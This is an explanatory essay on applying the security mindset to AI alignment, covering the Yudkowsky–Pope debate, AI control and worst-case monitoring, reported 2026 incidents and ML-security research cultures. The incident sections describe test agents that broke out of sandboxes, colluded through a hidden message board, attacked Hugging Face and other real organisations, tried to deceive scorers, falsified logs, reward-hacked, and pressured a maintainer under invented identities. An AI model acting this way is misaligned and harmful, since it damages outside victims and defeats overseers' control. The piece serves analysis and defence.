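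Ed Felten replied in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, that security people also try to get rid of failures that look harmless. For example, many companies that didn't want replies to their email sent it from a made-up address at donotreply.com. A man registered that domain and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have seen the danger by working out what might be sent to the address. They could also have protected themselves without foreseeing the problem, by using an address they controlled.

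### Ordinary paranoia and fewer assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. His 2017 fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* divides Schneier's mindset into two skills. In it, a security professional named Coral teaches a philanthropist named Amber. Coral calls the easier skill ordinary paranoia. People who have it imagine attacks, including strange ones, and block each attack they think of. The harder skill is defending against mistakes in your own reasoning about why the system is safe.

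Her main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an intruder will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The computer still has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so an intruder may be able to make it decrypt them too. Hiding more keys hardly helps, because an intruder who has found two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. If seven hiding places each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all seven failing would be one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance of a bug that exposes the whole disk, the risk is at least 5% however many keys there are.

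The better solution is to store only the result of putting each password through a one-way function, not the password itself. When a user logs in, the computer applies the same function to what the user types and compares the results. An intruder who reads the file can't use it to log in, so the system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Coral would still protect the file in case the function has a secret weakness, but she wants one main defence that should hold by itself. She compares relying on many weaker defences to an amateur applying twenty home-made codes in a row, which an intern at a codebreaking agency cracks in an afternoon.

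Yudkowsky described a system's security as resting on a story about why it is safe. Coral, a character in his dialogue on security mindset, suggests writing the story down, listing its factual assumptions and asking whether you believe each one, though she doubts that this advice will make anyone a good security engineer.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When someone told him that a dangerous leap in a few hours was unlikely, he answered that a designer should not have to guess the speed. The system could measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until a programmer approved the changes. It could also use only new abilities that an operator had approved, so that its safety would not depend on the operator noticing a bad one in time. Yudkowsky admitted that the design assumes the measurement works, and the pauses would take time. But it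 is sensible engineering even for someone who thinks a sudden leap very unlikely.

### Searches that find flaws without an attacker

Coral insists that the adversary is not essential to the problem. She imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input. About 10^2,400 inputs are possible, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Someone who submitted a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, since the chance per try is one in 10^2,300, but someone who understood the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from optimisation, meaning any process that selects strongly for a particular outcome, whether or not anyone involved is hostile.

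Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made the same comparison. He described a program with a dozen small flaws, none of them serious in ordinary use. Security is difficult because an intelligent attacker may find all twelve and combine them. A capable AI system also searches a huge number of options for those that best meet its objective, and the best are often extreme cases that its designer never pictured. Soares wanted developers to avoid creating an adversary in the first place, and he called building a hostile system and then trying to outwit it a losing game. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal behaved somewhat as he described, since it was only looking for spending data.

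FAR.AI's researchers gave the argument a more testable form in 2023. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, they pointed out that most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check the main one. In the most common arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a helper to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the helper scores highly. If the helper overrates certain bad answers, training rewards the main model for producing them. Such helpers do give high scores to gibberish, so developers have to add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its earlier behaviour. Human judges make mistakes too, and in one case training on their judgments produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object.

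The FAR.AI team also had evidence that a search can find weaknesses in a very strong system fairly easily. They trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A later opponent won 76% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than the two thousand or so that make it strongly superhuman. The team chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since their designers build them to beat opponents.

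The result does not show that a language model in training would exploit its helper as thoroughly. The team noted that developers usually keep training the helper, so people can correct it if they spot the exploit in time. In ratings they called subjective, they put the risk as high when the main model trains on a helper's scores, and low to medium when it only imitates human examples or when the helper only inspects the finished model. A final inspection becomes riskier if the developer adjusts the training and tries again after each failure, because the main model then gets several chances to pass by luck or deception.

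In March 2023, the team guessed that there was a 20% chance researchers would make AI systems robust before AI transforms society, a 45% chance they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance they never would. By robust, the team meant that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. The team preferred to look for alignment methods that work even if the models involved have exploitable flaws, which in effect follows Coral's advice by removing the assumption that the models are robust.

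### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about a project that starts badly. Amber has a stake in a company building drones to trade goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works, and insists that his drones will obviously not give money away to strangers. Amber hopes that tactful advice could raise the chance of a secure product from zero to 10%. Coral answers that such help multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points.

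The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, or 67%. A 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999, and doubling them gives 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. Plotting the probability against the number of doublings gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at a million to one. She thinks good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, but both chances round to 0.0%.

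| Chance at the start | After doubling the odds | After multiplying the odds by five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 26% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |

Modest improvements matter a great deal if alignment is near the middle of this curve, but hardly at all if it is near the bottom, where only a completely different approach will do. Nobody can determine from the arithmetic alone which is true. Small improvements can also add up, since ten independent doublings of the odds would raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%. Coral is pessimistic because of a judgment about people, namely that a project with the wrong leader won't accept ten such improvements.

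One commenter on the drone dialogue objected that nobody should be as sure as Coral is. To justify odds of a million to one, she would have to be wrong only about once in a million such predictions. If there is only a 1% chance that she has misjudged the company, and its chance of success in that case is 15%, then its overall chance is at least 0.15%, or 1,500 times her figure. Yudkowsky's definition of the security mindset includes doubt about one's own reasoning, so the objection criticizes his argument by his own standard.

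Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, questioned Yudkowsky's sense of how difficult problems are. Yudkowsky had cited generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other to produce images, as an example of a complicated idea that did not work at the first attempt. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within a day. One bad guess about machine learning is a reason to distrust confident starting odds, though it does not refute a forecast about alignment.

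### Whether people can learn the habit

Yudkowsky also claimed that the deeper skill is rare, that intelligence does not guarantee it and that many people may never acquire it. As evidence that it is rare, Coral points to the number of websites that require a punctuation mark in every password, a rule she considers useless. She concludes that an outside adviser cannot rescue Mr Topaz. She argues that someone with the skill needs a founder's authority, because managers without the skill cannot recognise it in others. She expects a secure version of a new product to take at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less.

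A critic in the comments complained that Yudkowsky had not supported the claim about talent, and a defender who had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky beforehand agreed that he had offered little evidence. Another commenter described a medical equipment company that made one of its developers head of security. The developer took courses, worked with consultants and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge other people's work and hire real specialists. This is one anonymous anecdote, but it fits the view of the advisers at 80,000 Hours that the habit comes with practice. Coral's warning about managers who cannot tell a good adviser from a merely plausible one seems sounder than her claim about talent, and the medical company needed several years to get past that problem.

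### Whether training is an opponent

Pope's main objection in 2023 was that alignment research usually has no adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and switch to whatever gets through. But a training method that gives an AI system decent values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because the mathematics of training does not change to defeat it. He accepted that security thinking applies to a released chatbot, since some users try to make it misbehave, but pointed out that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations toward its own jailbreaks.

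A steady 1% failure rate would still be alarming if one failure could be catastrophic. A developer who trained 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance of bad values, would probably produce at least one bad model. Pope argues that this risk would come from chance, with no opponent learning how to increase it.

Critics on the forum where the post appeared replied that training is a search process, even though it isn't hostile. It adjusts a model's weights until the model scores well on the training data, and many different models could do that. They think few of these models are well aligned and that most choices of data and scoring would produce one that isn't. On this view, developers have to ask how each choice could go wrong before training, which is the habit Schneier described.

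Pope expects the search to favour the models that developers want. He cited research on the language model RoBERTa, which learned a new task through superficial shortcuts when it had little general training, but came to prefer the rules a linguist would recognise when it had more. He also argued that a model seldom comes to want the thing it was scored on. For example, developers train language models to predict text, but a model told that it can influence its future training texts does not simply choose the ones that are easiest to predict. These observations are about current models, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with systems that plan and reason much better.

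The critics also said that a misaligned model would be an adversary even if the training process was not. Pope agreed, but answered that a possible future model cannot interfere with research now. The critics still worry that a method may work only because current models do not reason about it. Once a model can work out how its developers train and test it, it may behave well only while that serves its aims, in which case the developers could learn little from earlier successes.

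Other researchers doubt that a capable system would be drawn to extreme plans as Soares described. A system that is unsure what people want has reason to avoid extreme outcomes, because they are good for only a few of the goals it thinks people might have. It would also easily learn that people do not want to die. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the system having learned caution from people during training.

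The two sides agree more on strategy than the argument suggests. Pope wrote that developers should avoid creating hostile systems in the first place, as Soares also wanted, and said that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard that is. In Vienna, Nicholas Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that require resistance to every possible input.

### Networks that tolerate damage

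Pope also argued that intuitions from computer security do not suit neural networks. Changing one bit of a compiled program will probably crash it, but deleting some randomly chosen weights from a language model will hardly change its answers. Developers can often double a network's size or swap one of its components without breaking it. Pope compared machine learning to quantum mechanics, where analogies with familiar things mislead people.

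This objection is weak because it concerns random damage. Image classifiers also cope well with random noise, but they fail when an attacker chooses changes too small to see. Yudkowsky's argument was about chosen inputs, as the kilobyte example shows, and Schneier's leading examples, the ants and the SmartWater, had nothing to do with software. Later research supports the distinction. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the language-model defences they tested, and Rando and colleagues, several of them specialists in attacks, consider the problem harder to solve for text than for images.

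Pope's comparison does expose a gap in the argument for a security mindset. Coral can remove an assumption from the password system because programmers know exactly what the one-way function does. Nobody can write a comparable safety story for a model whose rules nobody wrote. The security mindset may therefore be good at showing that an alignment plan depends on doubtful assumptions without offering better ones.

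Pope also denied that good values require perfect robustness. Even a decent person would act badly under enough pain or exhaustion but tries to avoid such situations, and Pope thinks an AI system could do the same. FAR.AI's researchers partly agreed. They thought a well-aligned system with exploitable flaws need not be dangerous, particularly if it could repair itself, but they worried more about flaws in the helpers meant to align it.

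### The demand for a working exploit

Some people who know computer security say that alignment researchers have borrowed its suspicion without its standards of evidence. A forum writer called lc made this case in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "POC || GTFO" is hacker slang for "produce a proof of concept (a working demonstration of a flaw) or go away." Under this rule, researchers get credit only after they have made something fail, preferably a real product but at least a toy program.

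The rule corrects for people's tendency to remember correct predictions of disaster and forget the wrong ones. Nobody notices when a large company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack, so an expert who lists every conceivable failure will eventually look wise. According to lc, the security industry knows this problem well. Alignment researchers argue mostly about systems that don't exist, so they are more exposed to this bias and have fewer ways to learn that they were wrong.

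Another critic gave the example of "optimisation daemons", processes that might arise inside a model during training and work against its purpose. One small experiment seemed to produce such a process, but it went away in a second, more realistic experiment. The critic said hardly anyone shared the second result, but had no figures for how widely either one spread. Two toy experiments also can't settle whether the danger is real.

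Defenders of the security mindset say that anyone who claims a program has a particular flaw should demonstrate it. But they think anyone who claims a complicated program has no serious flaws should expect disbelief, even if nobody has demonstrated a flaw, because so many such claims have been wrong. They would treat developers' confidence that their alignment method will work in the same way. Critics answer that thousands of earlier failures justify this disbelief about software, but that AI has no such record yet.

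Security practitioners sometimes act before anyone has found an exploit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treats some crashes as security flaws because they show signs of corrupted memory, even if nobody has worked out how to exploit them. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on encryption that would survive quantum computers, when the best quantum computer had only factored the number 15. Mozilla could rely on a long record of similar bugs that proved exploitable, and the cryptographers on a proof that a large enough quantum computer would break existing encryption. Arguments about misaligned superintelligence have neither kind of support, though they have become less hypothetical since AI agents began breaking into outside systems in 2026.

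### Companies that fixed fraud as it came

A commenter on the drone dialogue who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy doubted that lax security is usually a mistake. Banks and other companies lose some money to fraud every year and would like to lose less, but the losses are a small part of their costs, and they spend a limited amount on prevention. He thought that if security experts were right that every hole is dangerous, the financial system should be about to collapse.

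Another commenter cited PayPal, whose founders had not expected fraud but succeeded largely because they became good at fighting it. He also quoted the investor Paul Graham, who in 2005 advised new companies to postpone heavy security because early software is mainly a way to find out what customers want.

Coral concedes that fixing bugs as they appear is a sound policy for software that handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone. She might even have accepted the drones if the company could repay the value of a day's cargo and checked paper receipts every evening. PayPal could learn from its mistakes because each fraud cost it a limited sum and showed up in its accounts. Some researchers hope that AI will develop in the same way, with failures that people notice and survive.

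This works better for some AI failures than others. Vassilev's advice to keep blocking harmful prompts until attacks become too expensive is close to what PayPal did, and it suits a chatbot with many petty abusers. It is less suited to hidden failures, such as the intrusion into the Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent, which the company took 54 days to discover. If a failure let a system permanently escape its developers' control, nobody could apply the lesson.

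### Worst-case assumptions as a research method

A researcher can assume the worst without expecting it, though people often hear the security argument as a prediction of disaster. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) argued that people confuse several separate reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will. He had made one of these mistakes himself until the day before he wrote the post.

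One reason to assume the worst case is that there really is an adversary. Another is that the researcher wants as general a solution as possible. Most ways of preventing a model from deceiving its developers depend on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow, which nobody knows in advance. A method that worked regardless would not need revising with each new model. A reader of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added a third reason, that the worst case is often much easier to think about. Assuming that a problem always occurs is simpler than any other assumption except that it never does.

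Suppose a team is designing a monitor to catch an agent that sabotages a company's software. If they try to estimate how a typical dishonest agent would behave, they have to guess at its abilities and motives, and they may argue about those guesses for months. If they instead assume that the agent knows how the monitor works and is trying to evade it, they can write an attack and test whether the monitor catches it. Team members could put the chance that their agent is dishonest anywhere from 1% to 50% without changing the experiment. Christiano and colleagues took this approach in their proofs about backdoors, although they did not expect ordinary training to hide anything as well as an adversary could.

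Assuming that an AI is hostile can waste effort. Pope thinks that no alignment technique could withstand every level of hostile intelligence and that none needs to, so a researcher who insists on that standard may reject techniques that would have worked. The assumption can also mislead a team that forgets why it was made. A monitor that fails against the most cunning agent its designers can simulate may still be adequate for the agent they have, and the failure is not evidence that their agent is cunning.

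### The crux

Pope and Yudkowsky agree that a capable misaligned system would be an adversary. They disagree about how likely careful but ordinary development is to produce one. Imagine a developer that trains a series of increasingly capable models, tests each one and corrects the faults it finds. Two conditions would make the security argument right:

- As the models improve, the chance that training produces one that exploits its developer's mistakes rises faster than the developer's ability to find those mistakes.
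- At least one such failure would do damage that nobody could reverse.

If the chance stays level or falls, as Pope expects, or if failures are visible and recoverable, as they were for PayPal, ordinary engineering should be enough, and developers would need the security mindset mainly against malicious users. Researchers can study how the chance changes. FAR.AI's team proposed measuring whether robustness improves with scale as quickly as capability does, and researchers could also train successively larger models against the same flawed overseer and count the exploits. They can't safely test whether a failure would be irreversible, so both sides have to rely on argument for that question.

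## AI systems as the attacker: evidence from tests and incidents in 2026

Pope and Yudkowsky argued about misaligned systems with little evidence from real ones. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents under test had attacked people or organisations outside the test. All three were measuring how well the agents could hack, and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see such behaviour. They show what some current models do when a task is hard and a way around it is available.

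### The model as an insider

The earlier threat model for an email assistant treated the assistant as part of the system being defended from outsiders. If the designer instead treats the model as a possible insider, the assistant becomes the adversary. It can already read the whole inbox and use the sending tool, so filtering incoming mail does not stop it. The designer can still make a testable promise, for example that the software around the model sends nothing until the user has approved the recipient and the text.

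Security engineers have long dealt with employees who abuse their access, and with careless ones who do as much damage by accident. They try not to depend on judging anyone's character. They give each employee only the access the job requires, a rule called least privilege, and keep logs that the employee cannot edit. They also require a second person to approve dangerous actions, such as large bank transfers. Research on AI control applies similar ideas to models that their developers do not trust.

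The comparison with employees is imperfect. A developer can test the same model thousands of times, which no employer can do with a clerk, but the threat of dismissal or prison has no obvious equivalent for a model. The two-manager rule also assumes that two managers will seldom become dishonest together, but copies of one model are likely to go wrong in the same way and may collude.

### The attack on Hugging Face

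In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires the agent to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the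 third works for Redwood Research.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to the police. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved and announced this on 21 July.

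There had been warnings since the spring, which OpenAI lists in its report:

- 8 May: an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, and tried without success to get onto the internet.
- 12 and 13 May: agents began leaving each other notes in the internal service.
- 26 May: agents reached the internet. Around that time an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
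- 5 July: after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline and replaced it, and testing resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alarm is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. The people who received the alarm treated it as concerning only one odd test, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not learn of the agents' messages or see why they mattered.

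### Cheating a check that did not exist

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents worked out within four hours how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. A paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so instead of simply submitting the flags, they spent days trying to deceive that scorer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it. OpenAI had not installed such a scorer, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

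Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. OpenAI, by contrast, mostly describes the attack as a search for solutions. The motive matters because stealing the answers spoils one test, while learning to deceive the scorer could spoil any training that relies on scorers. The investigators base their reading on a direct count, but they did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

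The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because this would manipulate a real person. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six records, and none did so.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI attributes this cooperation partly to training in which models learn to work together through an approved tool, and believes the habit spread to situations without one. This gives engineers reason to reconsider any plan to have one copy of this model approve another's dangerous actions.

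The agents also practised falsifying the records of their own commands. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained a false entry, although every false entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents' reasoning about concealment mostly concerned automated scorers and security checks. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of these findings. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could redact what they published. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read records that were often millions of words long. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

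### Six runs at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the connection was open. Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

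- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised the company as real, but it did not stop on that account.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. Early in the run, its reasoning called such an act "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
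- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When evidence emerged that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fair where the model had reason to believe its instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it had stopped believing them. Mythos 5 kept believing them through a long effort to register real accounts, and Anthropic agreed that this fell short of how it wants the model to behave. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed the intrusion.

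### Ten runs at the UK institute

On 28 July, security staff at AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. AISI had given the models internet access to measure what they could do at their best. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

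In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the attempt from succeeding.

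Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The Mythos 5 figures overstate how often it would do this independently, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 700 agents, out of tens of thousands launched | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
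| Internet access | Agents broke through the controls | Open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, months later in the earliest case | AISI, within days |
| Harm found | Servers, credentials and private code compromised | Three organisations entered | None |

### How much the test conditions explain

Faulty tests explain much of this behavior. Impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for other routes, and errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments in which agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when given the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. An instruction to stay within bounds is easy to add, but AISI's testers had left it out because they believed that models with alignment training did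 not need it.

But some agents at AISI acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI also found a cause in training. Reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend, became more common during the research model's training. In one exercise, the agent had to recreate a hidden program by comparing outputs. It found a flaw that exposed the program, copied the program, and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely afterwards. Probing of forbidden infrastructure also became more common during training.

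This bears on the dispute about whether training favours the behaviour developers want, because here it favoured behaviour that the developer did not want and had not noticed. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, and the rising rates come from the training of one unreleased family of models. It is unclear whether newer models are worse in general. Only the newest of the three Anthropic models stopped, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

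### Whether intent matters

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier calls such behavior "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genie who grants wishes too literally. The same could be said of the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

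It makes almost no difference to the victim whether an intruder is an AI agent looking for a loophole or a criminal. Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders, replace credentials and find out what they had taken, as it would after a criminal attack. An intrusion breaks a security policy whatever the motive, and an agent looking for a loophole tries many of the same ways of getting in as a thief.

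An agent's intent matters more when the developer decides what to fix. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's database. If its reasoning shows that it thought the hospital was part of a simulation, clearer instructions and closing the connection it used may be enough. If it knew the hospital was real and went ahead because training had rewarded breaking rules, the developer has to change the training. If it was also hiding its aims from the developer, good behaviour in later tests would be weak evidence that either fix had worked.

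The 2026 incidents mostly resemble the first two cases. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents that gave up their own chances to help others fit less well, since an agent concerned only with its own score would not have done so. The attempt to deceive the maintainer in the AISI test also shows that an agent can lie to people to complete a task its operators gave it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

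### What the laboratories changed

Most of the changes apply conventional security practice to test systems that previously lacked it. OpenAI now limits outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations and runs risky code inside virtual machines, with separate network controls outside them. It designs its defences assuming that agents may break any single layer, and it is building tools that use its own models to attack those defences regularly. Under its new rules for internal alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. That rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June better than another sensor would.

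Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and said that test environments, including those of outside suppliers, need the same security as its other systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports a temporary halt in training.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This fits the security mindset that Yudkowsky's character Coral argues for, and the way engineers plan for dishonest employees.

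Some of the measures have no real precedent in insider security. OpenAI is extending automatic monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the working text they write before acting, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. Employers cannot monitor employees' thoughts in this way. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That result comes from testing them on a known incident, and the monitoring depends on models continuing to write down their plans candidly. The agents in July showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect a scorer to look at it.

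OpenAI has also set thresholds at which staff must intervene during training, and is adding rewards meant to discourage unsafe behaviour. These changes adjust the same process that taught the model to cheat. If the new scorers have exploitable errors, training could reward a better-hidden version of the same behaviour.

Outsiders can check little of this. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the investigation objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for investigators to have the access and independence that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators at all had affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. Anthropic and AISI both planned to review their own incidents with METR. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause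 investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded both questions, so the explanation of how its agents learned to behave this way comes from OpenAI alone.

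## Where security and machine-learning research cultures clash

Several of the controls that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI added after the incidents of 2026 are routine in computer security. Their absence from the test environments is less surprising given that machine-learning researchers and security specialists learn different habits and earn credit for different results. The two groups have argued about these differences for years, mostly in papers on adversarial examples. Relations between security staff and AI safety researchers are less well documented.

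### Scores and breaks

Machine-learning researchers usually build their reputations by beating the best previous score on a benchmark. Security specialists typically contribute breaks, demonstrations that something people thought was safe can fail. Evtimov and colleagues write that researchers turned security into another benchmark score, robust accuracy, and held competitions in which attackers won points for lowering it and defenders for keeping it high.

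Nicholas Carlini described the difference between the two cultures in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. Training an image classifier on attacked pictures can raise its accuracy on such pictures from almost zero to perhaps 50% to 70%. Carlini called this good, but said that to an attacker, 70% means that one of about four tries will probably work. If each picture has an independent 30% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. This calculation applies to a spammer who can choose among a thousand pictures, but not to someone who needs the classifier to misread one particular picture, because repeating a failed attack on the same picture won't help.

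Carlini publishes even easy breaks because, he explained, the specialists who can see that a defence is weak seldom write a paper saying so. By his own estimate, with some caveats, his papers had broken more image-classifier defences than everyone else's combined. He attributed this to enjoying the work and getting to it first. Another reason may be that most researchers expect more credit for a new defence than for breaking an old one. Either way, checking defences depends on the interests of a few people. Of the 21 papers the interviewer counted from Carlini in 2024, only two or three were mainly about breaking particular defences.

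Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who worked at Microsoft, mostly on its AI red team, describe a different weakness of benchmarks in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. A safety benchmark measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. When newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, the team connected a jailbroken model to speech software and demonstrated an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The team also builds new tests for unfamiliar harms like this one, so a successful attack can lead to a benchmark on which other researchers try to improve scores.

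### The burden of proof

The designer of a defence reports the attacks it withstood, while a security reviewer assumes that the defence fails and asks how hard anyone has tried to break it. Carlini, Wagner and Athalye gave good reason for this suspicion in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by getting past seven of nine conference defences. They concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

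It is more workable for reviewers to ask whether skilled people who knew a defence's design have seriously tried to break it than to reject every defence that lacks a mathematical proof.

Reviewers at security conferences don't always apply even this standard. Reviewers at one accepted SABRE, the image defence that Carlini broke by changing one line of code at a time. In the podcast, he recalled breaking a defence from the same conference, apparently SABRE, in an hour or two, and he wasn't sure this was unusually easy.

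Research is harder to check when the code is private, as it was for about half the papers that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They recommend a "just culture", which assumes that people will make mistakes and treats the mistakes as lessons. This is a sensible answer to the security habit of publicly breaking other people's work, since researchers who expect humiliation have little reason to publish their code.

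The burden of proof shifts to researchers when the question is whether an attack matters in practice. Practitioners tend to doubt that an attack is worth defending against until someone has used it.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

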